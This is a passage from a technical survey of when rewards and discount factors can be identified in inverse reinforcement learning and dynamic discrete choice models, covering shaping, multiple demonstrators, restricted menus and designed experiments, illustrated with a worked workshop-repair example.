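A range of models lies in between. *Dynamic Logit With Choice Aversion* (Fudenberg and Strzalecki, 2015) treats the standard model as the special case in which the demonstrator always wants more options. In the other cases, she prefers to remove options worth less than some threshold. An earlier draft, *Recursive Stochastic Choice* (Fudenberg and Strzalecki, 2012), includes an "error-averse" rule that matches logit in one-off problems but penalises a menu for containing undesirable options.

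Suppose, for example, that each extra option carries a penalty, so that a menu of n options is worth κ log n less than in the standard model. The warning then lowers the log-odds of Y by (1 − κ)γ ln 2. A fall of 0.312 could come from a demonstrator with γ = 0.45 and κ = 0, as in the standard model, or from one with γ = 0.9 and κ = 0.5. The accuracy of the γ estimate therefore depends on the assumption about how people value having a choice. The result about shaping does not depend on κ, since the penalty is the same whichever payoffs the demonstrator has.

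### Menus that depend on past choices

Schiraldi and Levy (2020), in *Identification of Intertemporal Preferences in History-Dependent Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, make a stronger claim for menus. They study a demonstrator whose past choices affect which options she has but not the rewards of those options. They state two theorems: the data identify her discount factor if and only if the menu depends on at least her last two choices, and in that case the data also identify her reward up to a single constant, with no anchor action. If the second theorem were right, menus would remove shaping after all.

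The first theorem rests on the same comparison as Schneider's. In the usual model, only the present state matters, so the order in which a demonstrator made her choices carries no information about her preferences. But if tomorrow's menu depends on yesterday's choice as well as today's, two people in the same state today can make the same choice and face different menus tomorrow. Yesterday's choice then serves the same purpose as the warning. If the menu depended only on the latest choice, both people would face the same menu and there would be nothing to compare. Schiraldi and Levy show that a myopic demonstrator with suitable payoffs would then behave in the same way as a forward-looking one.

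As an example, suppose the earlier world with two states and two actions, "stay" and "switch", has a rule that anyone who switches twice in a row must stay the next time. All payoffs are 0, γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. When she has both options, the demonstrator switches 46% of the time if she stayed last time and 36% of the time if she switched. Her log-odds of switching are 0.407 lower in the second case, because a second switch would take away the option to switch at the next step. With a free choice at that step, she would stay 63.6% of the time, so being forced to stay lowers her value there by −log 0.636, or 0.452. Dividing 0.407 by 0.452 gives 0.9, the correct discount factor.

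This works in each state separately, so there are usually more equations than are needed to find the single unknown. Schiraldi and Levy use the extra equations to let the discount factor vary between states, as it might for patients whose risk of dying depends on their health. As with Schneider's method, the effects of the two actions on the menu must not cancel out. Schiraldi and Levy assume that the menus differ, which does not quite guarantee this.

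The second theorem fails in the same small world. The counterexample uses the same shaping as before, which adds 0.1 to the payoff for staying in state 1, 1 to the payoff for switching out of state 1, and −0.9 to the payoff for switching out of state 2.

Under the shaped payoffs, being in state 1 is worth exactly 1 more than under the original payoffs, regardless of the demonstrator's past actions or available options. In both states, she still switches 46% of the time after staying and 36% after switching. Neither set of payoffs depends on her history, so both satisfy the theorem's assumptions, yet they differ by more than a constant.

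Schiraldi and Levy miscount the independent equations in their proof. They take two actions, whose payoffs in |S| states give 2|S| unknowns, and compare two histories to get 2|S| equations. Adding a constant to all the payoffs leaves the equations unchanged, so they conclude that the rank is 2|S| − 1, but this shows only that the rank is at most 2|S| − 1. Shaping with any function of the state also leaves the equations unchanged, and there are |S| independent functions of this kind, so the rank is at most |S|. In the example, the proof needs three independent equations, but there are at most two.

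Schiraldi and Levy assume that payoffs do not depend on past choices, which leaves the observer with one free number for each state. If payoffs could also depend on the last two choices, there would be one for every combination of state and history. Under the assumption, any difference between the free numbers for two histories would have to vanish once the demonstrator had made enough identical choices for the histories to match, and working backwards from that point shows that the difference must have been 0 from the start. No such argument rules out potentials that depend only on the state. Schiraldi and Levy conclude that where habits or switching costs make payoffs depend on the past, the reward is not identified without further restrictions.

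Their assumption that transition probabilities can depend on history, which the proof does not use, could make the second theorem hold in some cases. If switching failed more often after a recent switch, hiding a shaping function would require payoffs that also depended on the last choice, which the model forbids. The observer might then recover the reward up to a constant. But the information would come from the changed transitions, as it does when Cao and colleagues compare two environments, so it would be available even if the menu never changed. Schneider, who relies only on menus, still fixes the payoff of one action in every state before recovering the others.

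## What can be learned if the discount factors are unknown?

The observer could infer the two workshop owners' shared payoffs because it knew that one owner had a discount factor of 0 and the other 0.9. People who watch real decisions rarely know the discount factors and have to infer them from the same choices as the payoffs. One way to do this is to use Schneider's restricted menus. Without them, or some other restriction, an observer can learn nothing about a single demonstrator's discount factor from its choices.

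### Every discount factor fits one demonstrator

The formula for the rewards that fit a noisy-optimal demonstrator was

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s')

The argument that any v gives a fitting reward does not depend on the true γ, so an observer can choose any γ from 0 up to 1, along with any v, and the resulting reward still reproduces the policy exactly. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, credit this result to a lemma that John Rust published in 1994 and to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), whose *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* derived exactly how far such models fall short of being identified.

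An anchor action does not help. It supplies the |S| missing values of v, so the observer has as many observed numbers as unknown payoffs, but γ is then one unknown too many. Suppose the observer knows that a repair costs the far-sighted workshop owner 1 in either state. Her behaviour fits every row of this table equally well:

| Assumed γ | Payoff of running a good machine | Payoff of running a worn machine | Predicted repair rate for a worn machine if half of repairs fail |
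|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.92 | −1.08 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 3.07 | 0.07 | 39% |
| 0.9 (true) | 4 | 1 | 31% |
| 0.99 | 4.21 | 1.21 | 29% |

She repairs the machine for the future benefit, so she would repair it much less often if repairs became unreliable. An observer who assumes she is myopic has to conclude that she slightly dislikes running a worn machine, and so wrongly predicts that she would still repair it 52% of the time.

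Despite this, economists usually choose a discount factor instead of estimating it. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2026) notes that most studies fix it between 0.9 and 0.99, while those that estimate it often find lower values.

### Two states with the same payoff

Abbring and Daljord, like Schneider, compare two states, x and y, in which an action has the same payoff. Their states differ in where the demonstrator's actions lead, not in which options she will have later. For example, a driver who collects loyalty points gets the same fuel from a purchase whether she is one or ten purchases away from a reward. If she buys more often when the reward is close, she must care about the future.

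They also assume an anchor action k with a payoff of 0 in every state. Write m(s) for −λ log π(k|s), which is how much more the demonstrator expects from choosing freely in s than from having to take k there. The value of a state is then m(s) plus the discounted value of wherever k leads. Applying this rule repeatedly gives

v = m + γ T_k m + γ² T_k² m + …

The observer can see everything in this series except γ and the scale λ. Now write D(s) for the row of T_a − T_k that belongs to state s, so that D(s)v is the change in expected next value from taking a instead of k. As in Schneider's method, subtracting the log-odds in one state from those in the other removes the equal payoffs:

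λ × [log-odds of a against k in x − the same log-odds in y] = γ [D(x) − D(y)] (m + γ T_k m + γ² T_k² m + …)

Economists call an equation of this kind a moment condition. Both sides are proportional to λ, which cancels, so γ is the only unknown.

The condition is simplest when choosing k makes the past irrelevant. In Rust's study of bus engines, replacing the engine resets its mileage to zero, so every term after the first vanishes and the equation is linear in γ. Suppose two buses have different mileages but the same running costs, and that next month the first will reach a mileage at which Zurcher replaces 2% of engines and the second a mileage at which he replaces 10%. The two values of m differ by log(10/2), or 1.61. If his log-odds of keeping the engine this month are 1.45 higher for the first bus, γ is 1.45/1.61, or about 0.9. Abbring and Daljord admit that equal running costs may be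 a questionable assumption for buses.

In general, the later terms remain and the equation can have several solutions. Abbring and Daljord construct an example with three states and two actions in which discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both fit. The difference between the two futures is worth about 0.12 under the lower discount factor and about 0.04 under the higher. Multiplying each value by its discount factor gives about 0.04, the observed difference in log-odds, so the demonstrator's choices fit both discount factors equally well. The inferred payoff of the action in state x depends on which discount factor is used, and is about 0.08 with the lower and 0.28 with the higher.

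However, Abbring and Daljord prove that only finitely many discount factors fit below any limit less than 1. The right-hand side is a power series in γ, and a non-constant power series can't take the same value at infinitely many points below, say, 0.99. The result requires that the log-odds differ between the two states, or that the difference in futures would matter to someone with a γ just above 0. Hao and colleagues tighten the bound to |S| − 1 solutions, so the three-state example already has the maximum. If taking k for ρ steps in a row erases the effect of the earlier choice, there are at most ρ solutions.

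A second pair of states with equal payoffs gives a second equation, and usually only the true γ solves both. In one of Abbring and Daljord's examples, 0.17 and 0.90 solve one equation and 0.07 and 0.90 solve the other, so the true value is 0.90. When they add errors to the choice probabilities that are too small to show at two decimal places, the solutions become 0.16 and 0.91 for one equation and 0.25 and 0.68 for the other. The closest solutions across the two equations are now 0.16 and 0.25, far from the true value. They recommend reporting every discount factor that comes close to solving both equations, which here gives two ranges, 0.10 to 0.28 and 0.79 to 0.91.

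Unlike the unrestricted model, a model with this assumption can be inconsistent with the data. In the workshop, running leads to the same next states whether the machine is good or worn, and so does repairing, so the right-hand side is 0 for every γ. If the observer wrongly assumed that running gives the same reward in both states, the left-hand side would be 3, and no discount factor would fit the data.

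### Payoffs with a known shape

Assuming exactly equal payoffs is hard to justify in many applications. Hao and colleagues use weaker restrictions from economic theory, such as that profit rises with market size, that each extra unit of capital adds less than the last, or that doubling all prices doubles costs. Each restriction is a linear equation or inequality in the payoffs. Since the payoffs that fit the data depend on γ, it becomes a polynomial equation or inequality in γ.

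Known equations about the rewards can narrow γ down to a few values, and known inequalities can narrow it down to ranges. Suppose the workshop's observer knows that a repair costs the same in both states and that running a worn machine pays at least 1.5 more than repairing it. The calculation behind the table above gives this difference as 2.32γ − 0.08, so γ must be at least 0.68.

The method can use any |S| independent equations about the payoffs instead of an anchor action, and each further equation can help to determine γ. Sometimes the observer can find γ without finding the payoffs. In Hao and colleagues' model of a firm entering and leaving a market, the observer knows the firm's operating profit but not its fixed cost, its entry cost or what it gets for its equipment when it leaves. If the observer assumes only that these three amounts don't depend on demand, they can't work out each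 one separately, but the true value of γ, 0.95, still solves every equation for γ.

Hao and colleagues also applied the method to farmers in Story County, Iowa, who chose which crops to plant between 2012 and 2023. For a group that planted corn after corn about 40% of the time, γ lies between 0.681 and 0.848 if payoffs rise with market profitability. Even the upper end is below the values most studies assume. The range also depends on the rest of the model, including how it divides fields into types that the researchers could not observe directly.

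### What a deadline adds

The assumption of equal payoffs also holds across two dates, instead of two states, when a payoff stays the same over time. Abbring and Daljord use this to extend their result to problems with a deadline. Comparing the last step with the one before it leaves at most one solution, again given an anchor action.

For example, the retiring workshop owner repairs 11.9% of worn machines and 0.67% of good ones on her last day. If a repair costs the same in both states, having a good machine that day is worth log(11.9/0.67), or 2.88, more than having a worn one. On the day before, her log-odds of running the machine are 2.59 lower than on the last day, so γ is 2.59/2.88, or 0.9.

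With one more day of data, the observer can drop the assumption about repair costs. Let c be the unknown difference between the payoffs of repairing a good machine and a worn one. The second-to-last day gives γ(2.88 + c) = 2.59. Two days before the last, her log-odds are 1.85 lower than on the last day, and the same reasoning gives γ(2.05 + c) = 1.85. Subtracting one equation from the other removes c and leaves 0.83γ = 0.74, so γ is 0.9 and c is 0. In the workshop, then, an observer who doesn't know γ needs one extra day of data, and must still know that she gets nothing for the machine at the end.

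### Two demonstrators fit every pair of discount factors

Would a second demonstrator do as much as a deadline? When the observer knew both discount factors, the two policies revealed w = γ1 v1 − γ2 v2 and d = v1 − v2. Neither calculation used the discount factors, which came in only at the last step:

v1 = (w − γ2 d) / (γ1 − γ2)

If the reward is unrestricted, an observer who doesn't know the two demonstrators' discount factors can assume any two different values and always find a value function, and hence a reward, that reproduces both policies exactly. This holds for any number of states and actions. The restrictions that could reveal a difference in tastes between the demonstrators don't involve the discount factors, so they can't reveal a wrong guess about those factors.

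For the two workshop owners, these are three of the possibilities, with the payoff of repairing a worn machine set to −1:

| Assumed γ of the far-sighted owner | Assumed γ of the myopic owner | Good machine, run | Good machine, repair | Worn machine, run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (true) | 0 (true) | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 9.85 | 1.94 | 3.91 |
| 0 | 0.9 | −3.28 | −6.20 | −1.08 |

The last row swaps the two owners' discount factors, so their behaviour doesn't even show which of them is more patient. In that row, a good machine is a burden, and one owner repairs less than the other because she plans ahead to avoid having one.

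The observer can rule out most of these pairs under the modest assumption that repairs cost the same in both states. The far-sighted owner's discount factor must then equal 0.9 plus 1.24 times the myopic owner's. Since discount factors must be below 1, the far-sighted owner's is between 0.9 and 1, and the myopic owner's is at most 0.08.

With a third demonstrator, the observer can calculate v1 in two ways, by comparing the first demonstrator with the second or with the third, and the two results must agree up to a constant. Writing both results in terms of the true value functions shows that only the true discount factors make them agree, provided that K contains only constants and that no weighted sum of the three value functions is constant. The second condition requires at least four states. The workshop has only two, and each new owner adds one number and one unknown discount factor,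 so the observer can't determine the discount factors however many owners there are.

### A test for candidate discount factors

Yao and colleagues study this problem with a reward that depends only on the state the demonstrator reaches. For demonstrator i, the equations are

λ log π_i(a|s) = Σ T(s'|s,a) [r(s') + γ_i v_i(s')] − v_i(s)

Once the observer chooses candidate discount factors, these equations are linear in r and the value functions. With n demonstrators there are n|S||A| equations and (n + 1)|S| unknowns. Yao and colleagues test whether the equations have a solution by comparing the rank of the coefficient matrix before and after adding the left-hand sides as an extra column. If the rank rises, no reward fits these discount factors. If it stays the same and equals (n + 1)|S| − 1, exactly one reward fits, up to a constant.

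As before, assuming a state-only reward has the same effect as adding one more demonstrator. A single demonstrator's behaviour is still consistent with any discount factor γ', because adding (γ − γ')v(s) to the reward compensates for the change. With two demonstrators, the same correction must work for both, so (γ1 − γ1')v1 and (γ2 − γ2')v2 must differ only by a constant. If K contains only constants, wrong discount factors can satisfy this only when one value function is a multiple of the other plus a constant.

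### Two obvious methods that fail

Trying every combination of discount factors soon takes a lot of computation. Yao and colleagues show that two alternatives fail, both of which extend a standard algorithm to choose the discount factors along with the reward.

For demonstrators who always act optimally, one of Ng and Russell's original algorithms uses linear programming to find a reward under which every observed action is optimal and beats the next best by as much as possible. The simple extension maximises the sum of these margins over all the demonstrators. In a small test problem, it gave three demonstrators the discount factors 0, 1 and 1. The two given a discount factor of 1 behaved differently, which a shared reward can explain only if they were indifferent between their two ways of behaving.

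Yao and colleagues' alternative first solves a linear programme to find the choices in which the observed action can be strictly better than another. It rejects the candidate discount factors if two demonstrators can't be told apart in any state. Otherwise, it looks for the reward that maximises the smallest margin by which the observed action is better in those choices.

For noisy-optimal demonstrators, the usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the reward under which the observed actions are most probable. Yao and colleagues examine a version that weights the log-probability of an action t steps into the future by γ^t, and show that the true reward and discount factors need not maximise the weighted total. Log-probabilities are negative, so lowering γ shrinks the later terms and raises the total even when the fit gets slightly worse. This problem would not arise if every step had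 equal weight.

Their second algorithm fixes a candidate set of discount factors, solves for the reward, and checks whether the resulting policies visit each kind of state as often as the demonstrators do. If the frequencies match closely enough, the candidate's score is the total discounted entropy of the policies. Otherwise, the score is a penalty for the mismatch. Both algorithms choose the next candidates by Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of the score built from the candidates tried so far.

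### The experiments

Yao and colleagues used three test problems, each with three demonstrators. In the "toy" problem, the demonstrator chooses among a 95% chance of moving to a final state with a reward of 10, a 90% chance of getting there through a state with a reward of 6, and a 60% chance of getting there through a state with a reward of 7. If the move fails, the demonstrator tries again. In the "big-small" gridworld, a nearby goal has a reward of 2 and a distant one has a reward of 20. In the "cliff" gridworld, the route to a reward of 20 runs along an edge, and falling off carries a penalty of 10.

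They first applied the rank test to noisy-optimal demonstrators, trying every combination of three discount factors in steps of 0.01, about a million in all. In each problem, only the true combination passed. With two demonstrators in the toy problem, every pair of different discount factors passed, as expected from the argument above. For about 40% of the resulting rewards, a planner using the reward in new versions of the task lost, on average, more than half of the attainable value.

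In the toy problem, the result for three demonstrators is weaker than it looks, because a grid search for exact fits misses any between grid points. Each demonstrator has a real choice in only one state. Its discount factor affects that choice only through the value of having to try again, which shifts the log-odds of the three actions in fixed proportions. The first demonstrator therefore gives us two numbers, and each of the others adds one more. That makes four numbers for six unknowns (three relative payoffs and three discount factors).

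So other combinations must also fit. For example, suppose λ = 1 and the reward is 0 in the starting state and 10 on every step in the final state. Demonstrators with the true discount factors of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95 then behave exactly like demonstrators with discount factors of 0.3, 0.45 and 0.7904 whose rewards are −10.6 in the starting state, 6.6 and 13.3 in the intermediate states and 10 in the final state. The grid contains 0.79 but not 0.7904. The gridworlds have many more states in which the demonstrators choose, so the uniqueness is more credible there.

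Neither algorithm recovered the discount factors accurately, though both put them in the right order. For the noisy-optimal demonstrators, the results were:

| Problem | True discount factors | Learnt discount factors | Average loss in new versions of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | 0.3, 0.5, 0.95 | 0.53, 0.82, 0.98 | 21% |
| Big-small | 0.1, 0.45, 0.9 | 0.30, 0.62, 0.98 | 4% |
| Cliff | 0, 0.2, 0.52 | 0, 0.31, 0.55 | 0% |

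None of the estimated discount factors is too low, probably because the score, a discounted sum of entropy, grows with γ and the algorithm accepts approximate matches. The linear-programming method, which Yao and colleagues tested on demonstrators who always acted optimally, lost less than 4% in all three problems. The inferred rewards were therefore useful for similar tasks even when the estimated discount factors were far from the true ones.

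### Assuming the wrong discount factor

An analyst who fixes the discount factors in advance and gets them wrong will find either that no reward fits or that a wrong reward fits perfectly. If the reward is unrestricted and there are one or two demonstrators, a wrong reward always fits, provided the analyst assumes different discount factors when there are two. The analyst therefore cannot detect the mistake from the data. With three or more demonstrators, wrong discount factors usually leave the equations without a solution. But differences in the demonstrators' tastes would have the same effect, as would a present-biased demonstrator, who has no single discount factor. Policies estimated from data also never satisfy the equations exactly, so the analyst has to judge whether the mismatch is too large to be due to chance.

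If the analyst uses γ' instead of γ and keeps the same value function, the error in each action's inferred payoff is (γ − γ') times the expected value of the next state. The error therefore depends on long-run value rather than the size of the immediate payoffs. If two actions lead to states whose values differ by 500, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor shifts the inferred difference between their payoffs by 5.

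Behaviour doesn't show how large these stakes are. If the shaped payoffs in the earlier world with the actions "stay" and "switch" are multiplied by 1,000, they become 100 for staying in state 1, 1,000 for switching out of it and −900 for switching out of state 2. A demonstrator with γ = 0.9 still switches half the time, as if every payoff were 0. But with γ = 0.89, its log-odds of switching out of state 1 would be 10, and it would do so more than 99.99% of the time. An analyst who assumed 0.89 would therefore reject the true payoffs and accept payoffs of 0. Any error in the discount factor, however small, could mislead the analyst unless they can also limit how much the values of different states could differ.

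## What can be learned from a demonstrator who always takes the best action?

Most of the positive results so far depend on noise in the demonstrator's choices. When a noisy-optimal workshop owner repairs a worn machine 52% of the time, that percentage shows how close the two actions are in long-run value. An always-optimal owner with the same payoffs repairs it every time, whether repairing is better by 0.4 or by 400. An observer therefore learns which action is better but not by how much, so the earlier equations become inequalities.

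### The rewards that make a policy optimal

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result for a reward R that depends only on the state. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a and in every state,

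(T_π − T_a)(I − γT_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

Here T_π is the transition matrix of a demonstrator who follows π. The product (I − γT_π)⁻¹R is the value v of following π forever, so the condition says that no other action leads to a higher expected value at the next step. If the reward also depends on the action, the immediate payoffs join the comparison:

r(s,π(s)) − r(s,a) + γ(T_π − T_a)v ≥ 0

There are |S|(|A| − 1) of these inequalities, as many as the numbers that a noisy-optimal demonstrator supplies. The workshop has two. At γ = 0.9, the owner runs a good machine and repairs a worn one exactly when

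r(worn,run) − r(worn,repair) ≤ 0.474 × [r(good,run) − r(worn,repair)] ≤ r(good,run) − r(good,repair)

With the true payoffs, the three quantities are 2, 2.37 and 5, so the payoffs could change considerably without changing her behaviour.

A reward of 0 everywhere satisfies every inequality, because every action is optimal for someone who wants nothing. Amin and Singh point out that more data can't fix this. Someone who wants nothing may happen to act as if she wanted something, so any method that always recognised indifference would also misread people who do have preferences. The observer therefore has to assume that the demonstrator cares about something.

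Each additional demonstrator adds inequalities. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, find the set of rewards that fits each demonstrator and take the intersection, which can shrink but never grow as demonstrators are added. They allow each demonstrator to fall short of the optimum by a stated amount, which is 0 for one who always acts optimally. A reward that is the same everywhere stays in the intersection, and they warn that a solver may return it. Yao and colleagues' linear programme, described earlier, avoids such answers by looking for large margins, but this only selects among the rewards that fit and adds no evidence about which is true.

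### Two discount factors

The workshop example shows how much information is lost without noise. A myopic owner who always acts optimally runs the machine in either state, while one with γ = 0.9 repairs it when it is worn. Suppose we shape the payoffs at γ = 0.9, using a function that equals x for a good machine and 0 for a worn one. The far-sighted owner's behaviour stays the same for every x. When both owners were noisy-optimal, the myopic owner's behaviour fixed x at exactly 0. Now she only has to prefer running a worn machine, which pays 1, to repairing it, which pays −1 − 0.9x, so x can take any value above about −2.22.

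For example, x = −2 gives payoffs of 2 for running a good machine, −1.2 for repairing it, 1 for running a worn machine and 0.8 for repairing it. With these payoffs, both owners would behave as they really do. But if half of all repairs failed, the true far-sighted owner would stop repairing, while one with these payoffs would continue. For the latter, repairing a worn machine would be worth about 11.7, compared with 10 for running it forever.

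### Sweeping through the discount factors

An observer might learn more by watching a demonstrator at every discount factor. As γ rises from 0 towards 1, the best policy changes at only finitely many points. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) explain why in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. The value of a fixed policy solves a system of linear equations that contains γ, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between the values of two policies is also such a ratio, so it is 0 either at every discount factor or at only finitely many. With finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many policies to compare, so the best policy can change at only finitely many discount factors.

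*Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Feinberg and He, 2026) shows that at a point where the best policy changes, the policies that are best on either side are both optimal. The demonstrator is therefore indifferent between them at that point, which gives the observer an equation instead of the inequalities available everywhere else.

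Suppose a demonstrator can have a reward of 1 now or R two steps later, and nothing else. She waits if γ²R is more than 1. If a demonstrator with γ = 0.5 takes the 1 and another with γ = 0.9 waits, R can be anything from 1/0.81, or about 1.23, to 4. If the observer knew that the choice switched at exactly γ = 0.7, R would have to be 1/0.49, or about 2.04. The observer can approach the switch by repeatedly finding a demonstrator whose discount factor is halfway between the highest one seen to take the 1 and the lowest one seen to wait. Ten more demonstrators chosen this way would narrow R to a range of about 0.002 if the switch is near 0.7.

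This works because R is the only unknown. If waiting also brings an unknown payoff m after one step, a switch at a discount factor of 0.7 means only that 0.7m + 0.49R = 1. Both m = 0 with R = 2.04 and m = 1 with R = 0.61 satisfy this equation, and they predict the same choice at every other discount factor.

An observer who sees the same behaviour at two discount factors can't assume it is the same at every discount factor between them. In one of Grand-Clément and Petrik's examples, the demonstrator chooses between a payoff of 1 now and a payoff of 6 after one step followed by a loss of 8 after two. With discount factor γ, the second option is worth 6γ − 8γ², which is above 1 only when γ is between 0.25 and 0.5. Demonstrators with discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9 would both take the 1, so an observer who saw only those two would miss that the best action changes at 0.25 and changes back at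 0.5.

More switches give more equations, but there may still be too few to determine the payoffs. Grand-Clément and Petrik also show how to choose a sequence of later payoffs so that the best option switches at any chosen set of discount factors. Five payoffs allow four switches. If these are at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the payoffs could be 0.9, 1.04, −3.65, 5.21 and −2.60. They could also be 0.8, 2.08, −7.29, 10.42 and −5.21, because this doubles the gap between the two options at every discount factor, which doesn't move the switches.

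In the workshop, a full sweep does fairly well. The owner starts repairing worn machines when γ reaches 2/3, and this is her only switch. It gives the equation

r(worn,run) − r(worn,repair) = 2/3 × [r(good,run) − r(worn,run)]

Setting the two payoffs for running the machine to their true values, 4 and 1, fixes the scale and the zero point. The payoff of repairing a worn machine must then be −1. Only the payoff of repairing a good machine is still unknown. No owner does this at any discount factor, so the sweep shows only that its payoff is at most 1.5. The observer could now correctly predict that the far-sighted owner would stop repairing the machine if half of the repairs failed.

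The reward is harder to determine in larger problems. With 100 states and 5 actions, the observer would need 498 independent equations to determine it up to scale and a constant. These equations come from the demonstrator's switches between actions as the discount factor changes. The number of switches depends on the true reward, so the observer can't get more equations by watching more closely. An action that isn't optimal at any discount factor doesn't appear in any equation.

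### Taking away the favourite

An observer can learn more about a demonstrator who always takes the best action by also watching her choose from smaller menus, though these add nothing when the demonstrator is noisy-optimal. If someone always picks tea from a menu of tea, coffee and juice, and picks coffee when the tea runs out, the observer knows that she ranks tea first, coffee second and juice third.

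Economists have built a theory of choice on comparisons between the option a person chooses and the others available. Bossert and Suzumura (2009) explain in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality* that one option is revealed preferred to another if a person chooses it when the other is available. Under Paul Samuelson's 1938 weak axiom, the person's choices should then never reveal the opposite preference.

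If an observer sees choices from every menu of two or three options, a single ranking explains them exactly when they are consistent from one menu to another. Wakker (1989) credits this result to Kenneth Arrow's work of 1959. Amartya Sen showed in 1971 that several definitions of consistency become equivalent when all these menus are included. The choices from pairs establish the complete ranking, but the triples are needed to check that a ranking exists. Without them, someone could pass the consistency test while choosing tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea, which no ranking fits. An observer who already assumes that the demonstrator is always optimal needs only the pairs.

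A ranking has no sizes, though. Tea, coffee and juice could be worth 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 2 and 1.

In sequential tasks, a demonstrator's response to losing her best action also depends on how long it is unavailable. Suppose a demonstrator with γ = 0.9 has three actions in some state. The first gives a reward of 10 and keeps her there, the second gives 0 and keeps her there, and the third gives 5 and ends the task. She takes the first every time, for a discounted return of 100. If the first is unavailable for one step, she takes the second and then returns to the first, for a discounted return of 90. If the first is permanently unavailable, waiting gives her nothing, so she takes the third. Both choices are informative, but an observer who confused a temporary restriction with a permanent one would draw the wrong conclusion about her rewards.

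### Comparing two policies directly

Permanently restricting the demonstrator's actions makes it possible to compare two policies that differ in only one state. If she has two actions in that state and one in every other state, she has only two policies to choose from, and her choice shows which has the higher long-run value.

The workshop allows four such comparisons. The last column shows what each choice implies about the payoff of repairing a good machine if the observer knows the other three payoffs:

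| Restriction | Value of running | Value of repairing | Her choice | Payoff of repairing a good machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must run a good machine, chooses for a worn one | 10 | 13.7 | Repair | No information |
| Must repair a good machine, chooses for a worn one | 10 | −10 | Run | Below 1.22 |
| Must run a worn machine, chooses for a good one | 13 | −10 | Run | Below 1.30 |
| Must repair a worn machine, chooses for a good one | 16.3 | −10 | Run | Below 1.63 |

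The unrestricted owner's behaviour already implies the first and last rows. The second row is new and lowers the upper limit from 1.63 to 1.22. If the reward for repairing a good machine were above 1.22, an owner who had to repair a good machine every day would also repair a worn machine to make it good.

These comparisons contain everything that can be learned from menus at a given discount factor. A policy is optimal on a menu exactly when changing its action in any single state, within the menu, would not improve it, so the choice from any larger menu follows from comparisons of this kind. The number of comparisons is always finite, but it can be very large. With 10 states and 5 actions, there are about 195 million.

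A finite number of comparisons usually leaves a range of possible rewards, because each comparison shows only which of two weighted sums of payoffs is larger. Unless the demonstrator is exactly indifferent somewhere, every comparison has some margin, so a small enough change to the payoffs alters none of the choices. In the workshop, we could move each of the four payoffs up or down by as much as 0.18 without changing the owner's choice on any menu. The choices also set no lower limit on the payoff of repairing a good machine.

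The demonstrator's choices from every menu also stay the same if the reward is scaled by a positive constant or shaped at the demonstrator's own discount factor, because neither changes which of two policies is better. For example, the shaped workshop payoffs from the first section give the same choice in every row of the table.

An observer learns less from an always-optimal demonstrator's choices on every menu than from one noisy-optimal policy on the full menu. The noisy-optimal policy determines the reward up to shaping, so the observer could use it to work out what an always-optimal demonstrator with the same reward would choose on any menu. The observer can't recover the noisy-optimal policy from the optimal choices, because those choices show which actions are better but not by how much.

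Observing the demonstrator with every menu at every discount factor combines both sources of information. In the workshop, this lowers the upper limit on the payoff of repairing a good machine to 1, the payoff of running a worn one, but still sets no lower limit. If repairing a good machine had a higher payoff than that, a patient enough owner who had to run worn machines would rather repair her good machine forever than let it wear out.

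### Experimenters who design the environment

In Amin and Singh's setting, the experimenter can set every transition probability, and so can recover a state-only reward, up to scale and a constant shift, from demonstrators who always take the best action.

The method begins by finding the best and worst states. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the demonstrator either stay where she is or move to the other state in the pair. Her choice shows which state has the higher reward. One experiment can test all the pairs at once, so each round halves the number of candidates.

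The experimenter then makes the best and worst states impossible to leave. In every other state, the demonstrator can stay forever or accept a gamble that sends her to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1, a demonstrator in a state with reward 0.3 accepts the gamble when α is 0.5 and refuses it when α is 0.8. The experimenter repeatedly halves the range that contains the α at which she switches, until it is narrow enough. Each state can have its own α, so the searches run at the same time. For 100 states, seven experiments find the best state, seven more find the worst, and another ten measure all the other rewards to within 0.001 of the difference between the best and worst rewards.

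Gambles can reveal more than the other changes because the experimenter can adjust them continuously, and separately for each state. Each answer still gives only an inequality, but the experimenter can choose the next question to halve the remaining range. Removing an action doesn't allow this kind of adjustment. The discount factor can vary continuously, but it applies to the whole problem, so the observer can't use it to test a particular payoff.

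Amin and Singh call total control of the environment unrealistic, so they also study an experimenter who can choose only from a limited set of environments, such as a maze with different walls added. Adding a wall is similar to changing the action set, because it removes a move. In one illustration, the demonstrator always heads for location x until added walls show that she prefers location y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. If γ is 0.8 and there are no other rewards in the maze, the reward at y must be at least 0.8⁷, or 21%, of the reward at x.

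They tested the idea on mazes of 100 cells, where one cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, the largest error in any cell averaged more than 5, even for the best estimate they obtained. When they use several mazes, they choose each new one to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible, and they prove that this method needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy.

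In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), a person has the same private reward in every task, and the experimenter adds a known reward for the task itself. A driver might have a private reward for courtesy to pedestrians and receive an added reward for parking. In the paper's method, the demonstrator can stay in a state or leave for a fixed reference state, and the experimenter varies the bonus for staying. If she stays for a bonus of 0.5 but leaves when it is 0.25, the state is worth between 0.25 and 0.5 less to her than the reference state. Because the bonuses are in known units, the experimenter also learns the scale of her private reward, which can't be learned from gambles alone.

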